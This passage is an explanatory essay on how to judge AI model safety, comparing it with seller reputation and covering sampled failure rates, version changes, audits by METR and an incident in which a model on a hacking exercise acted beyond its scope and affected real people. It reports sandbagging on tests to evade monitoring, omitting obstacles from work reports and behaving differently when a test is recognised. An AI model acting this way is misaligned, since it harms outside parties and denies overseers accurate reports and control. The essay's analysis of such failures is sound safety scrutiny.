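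For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be to count failures in a random sample of real use. The forecast of misbehaviour in the GPT-6 Astra card is a step in this direction, based on simulated traffic from OpenAI's own use of its coding agent Codex. Many chatbot failures are harder to count than crashes, though, because users often don't notice them.

### Where the comparison with sellers fails

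Comparing AI models with online sellers is too generous to the models in some respects. An eBay seller whose account is worth $10,000 has a reason not to steal $500, but a model may have no future business to lose. Its developer does, and will retrain or withdraw a model that causes a scandal, though it isn't clear that this prospect restrains the model while it works. If a model does care about its future, it may even have an incentive to deceive its testers. Kumari writes that Anthropic considers it possible that a misaligned model would underperform on a test to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

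Copies of a model also share their faults. If each of 1,000 independent sellers has a 1% chance of planning an exit scam, about ten of them will do it. If 1,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that it has a serious hidden fault, the expected number of affected companies is also ten, but the likely outcomes are none or all 1,000. Using ten copies of one model therefore doesn't reduce a company's risk from such a fault the way splitting orders among several sellers reduces a buyer's risk from a scam.

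AI developers also release new versions quickly, and an old test record then describes a different system, as it does when the owner of a registered agent replaces the software behind it. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after the one for GPT-6 Astra. The new model did about as well as the old one on most alignment tests, but it more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Anthropic found mixed results when it compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 on its standard safety tests.

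In other respects, an AI model is much easier to study than a seller. A developer can offer a model the same simulated $2,000 camera sale 1,000 times, with no memory of the earlier offers, which is impossible with a human seller. The developer can also vary one detail at a time to see whether higher stakes or weaker supervision change what the model does. How far the results apply to real sales depends on whether the model distinguishes the simulated sale from a real one.

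Researchers can also look inside a model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how researchers found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to recognising a test, then suppressed them while the model worked. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This method directly measures how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, which no marketplace can do with a seller. But it covers only the patterns the researchers found, and if suppressing them has no effect, they might have suppressed the wrong ones.

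### What incidents add

Safety tests cover planned situations, so reports of unplanned failures usefully supplement them. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported one from its own testing. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

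Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% range from about 11% to 35%. This rate applies to a model working on a hacking task with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, not to ordinary conversations. It shows that a serious failure could be common in one setting. A test of single harmful requests cannot detect this, however many requests it includes.

Unlike most incident reports, this one includes the number of runs. Readers usually learn that something went wrong but not how often the system behaved properly. Incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed are also missing, just as eBay ratings leave out buyers who gave no feedback. Incident reports can therefore prove that a failure is possible, but they can seldom show how rare it is. They also improve later tests. OpenAI built its honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic has temporarily stopped running many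 tests that give models internet access.

### What outside audits add

An outside auditor can examine the whole argument for a model's safety, including evidence that the developer does not publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

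If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much harm, the next version may be less safe even if its test scores are the same. METR's later work suggests that the next version comes sooner than it used to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

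Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have learned this from a test score. But the review was light and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing.

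In November METR published two further reviews, for which it had much more access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help competitors speed up their own research.

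METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Its independence is still limited because companies, unlike banks facing an examiner, decide for themselves how much auditors may see, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. An auditor that needs to be invited back has some reason to be polite, as eBay buyers did when sellers could rate them in return. METR's published criticism suggests that it has resisted this pressure so far, but readers have to trust its account of what the redacted evidence shows.
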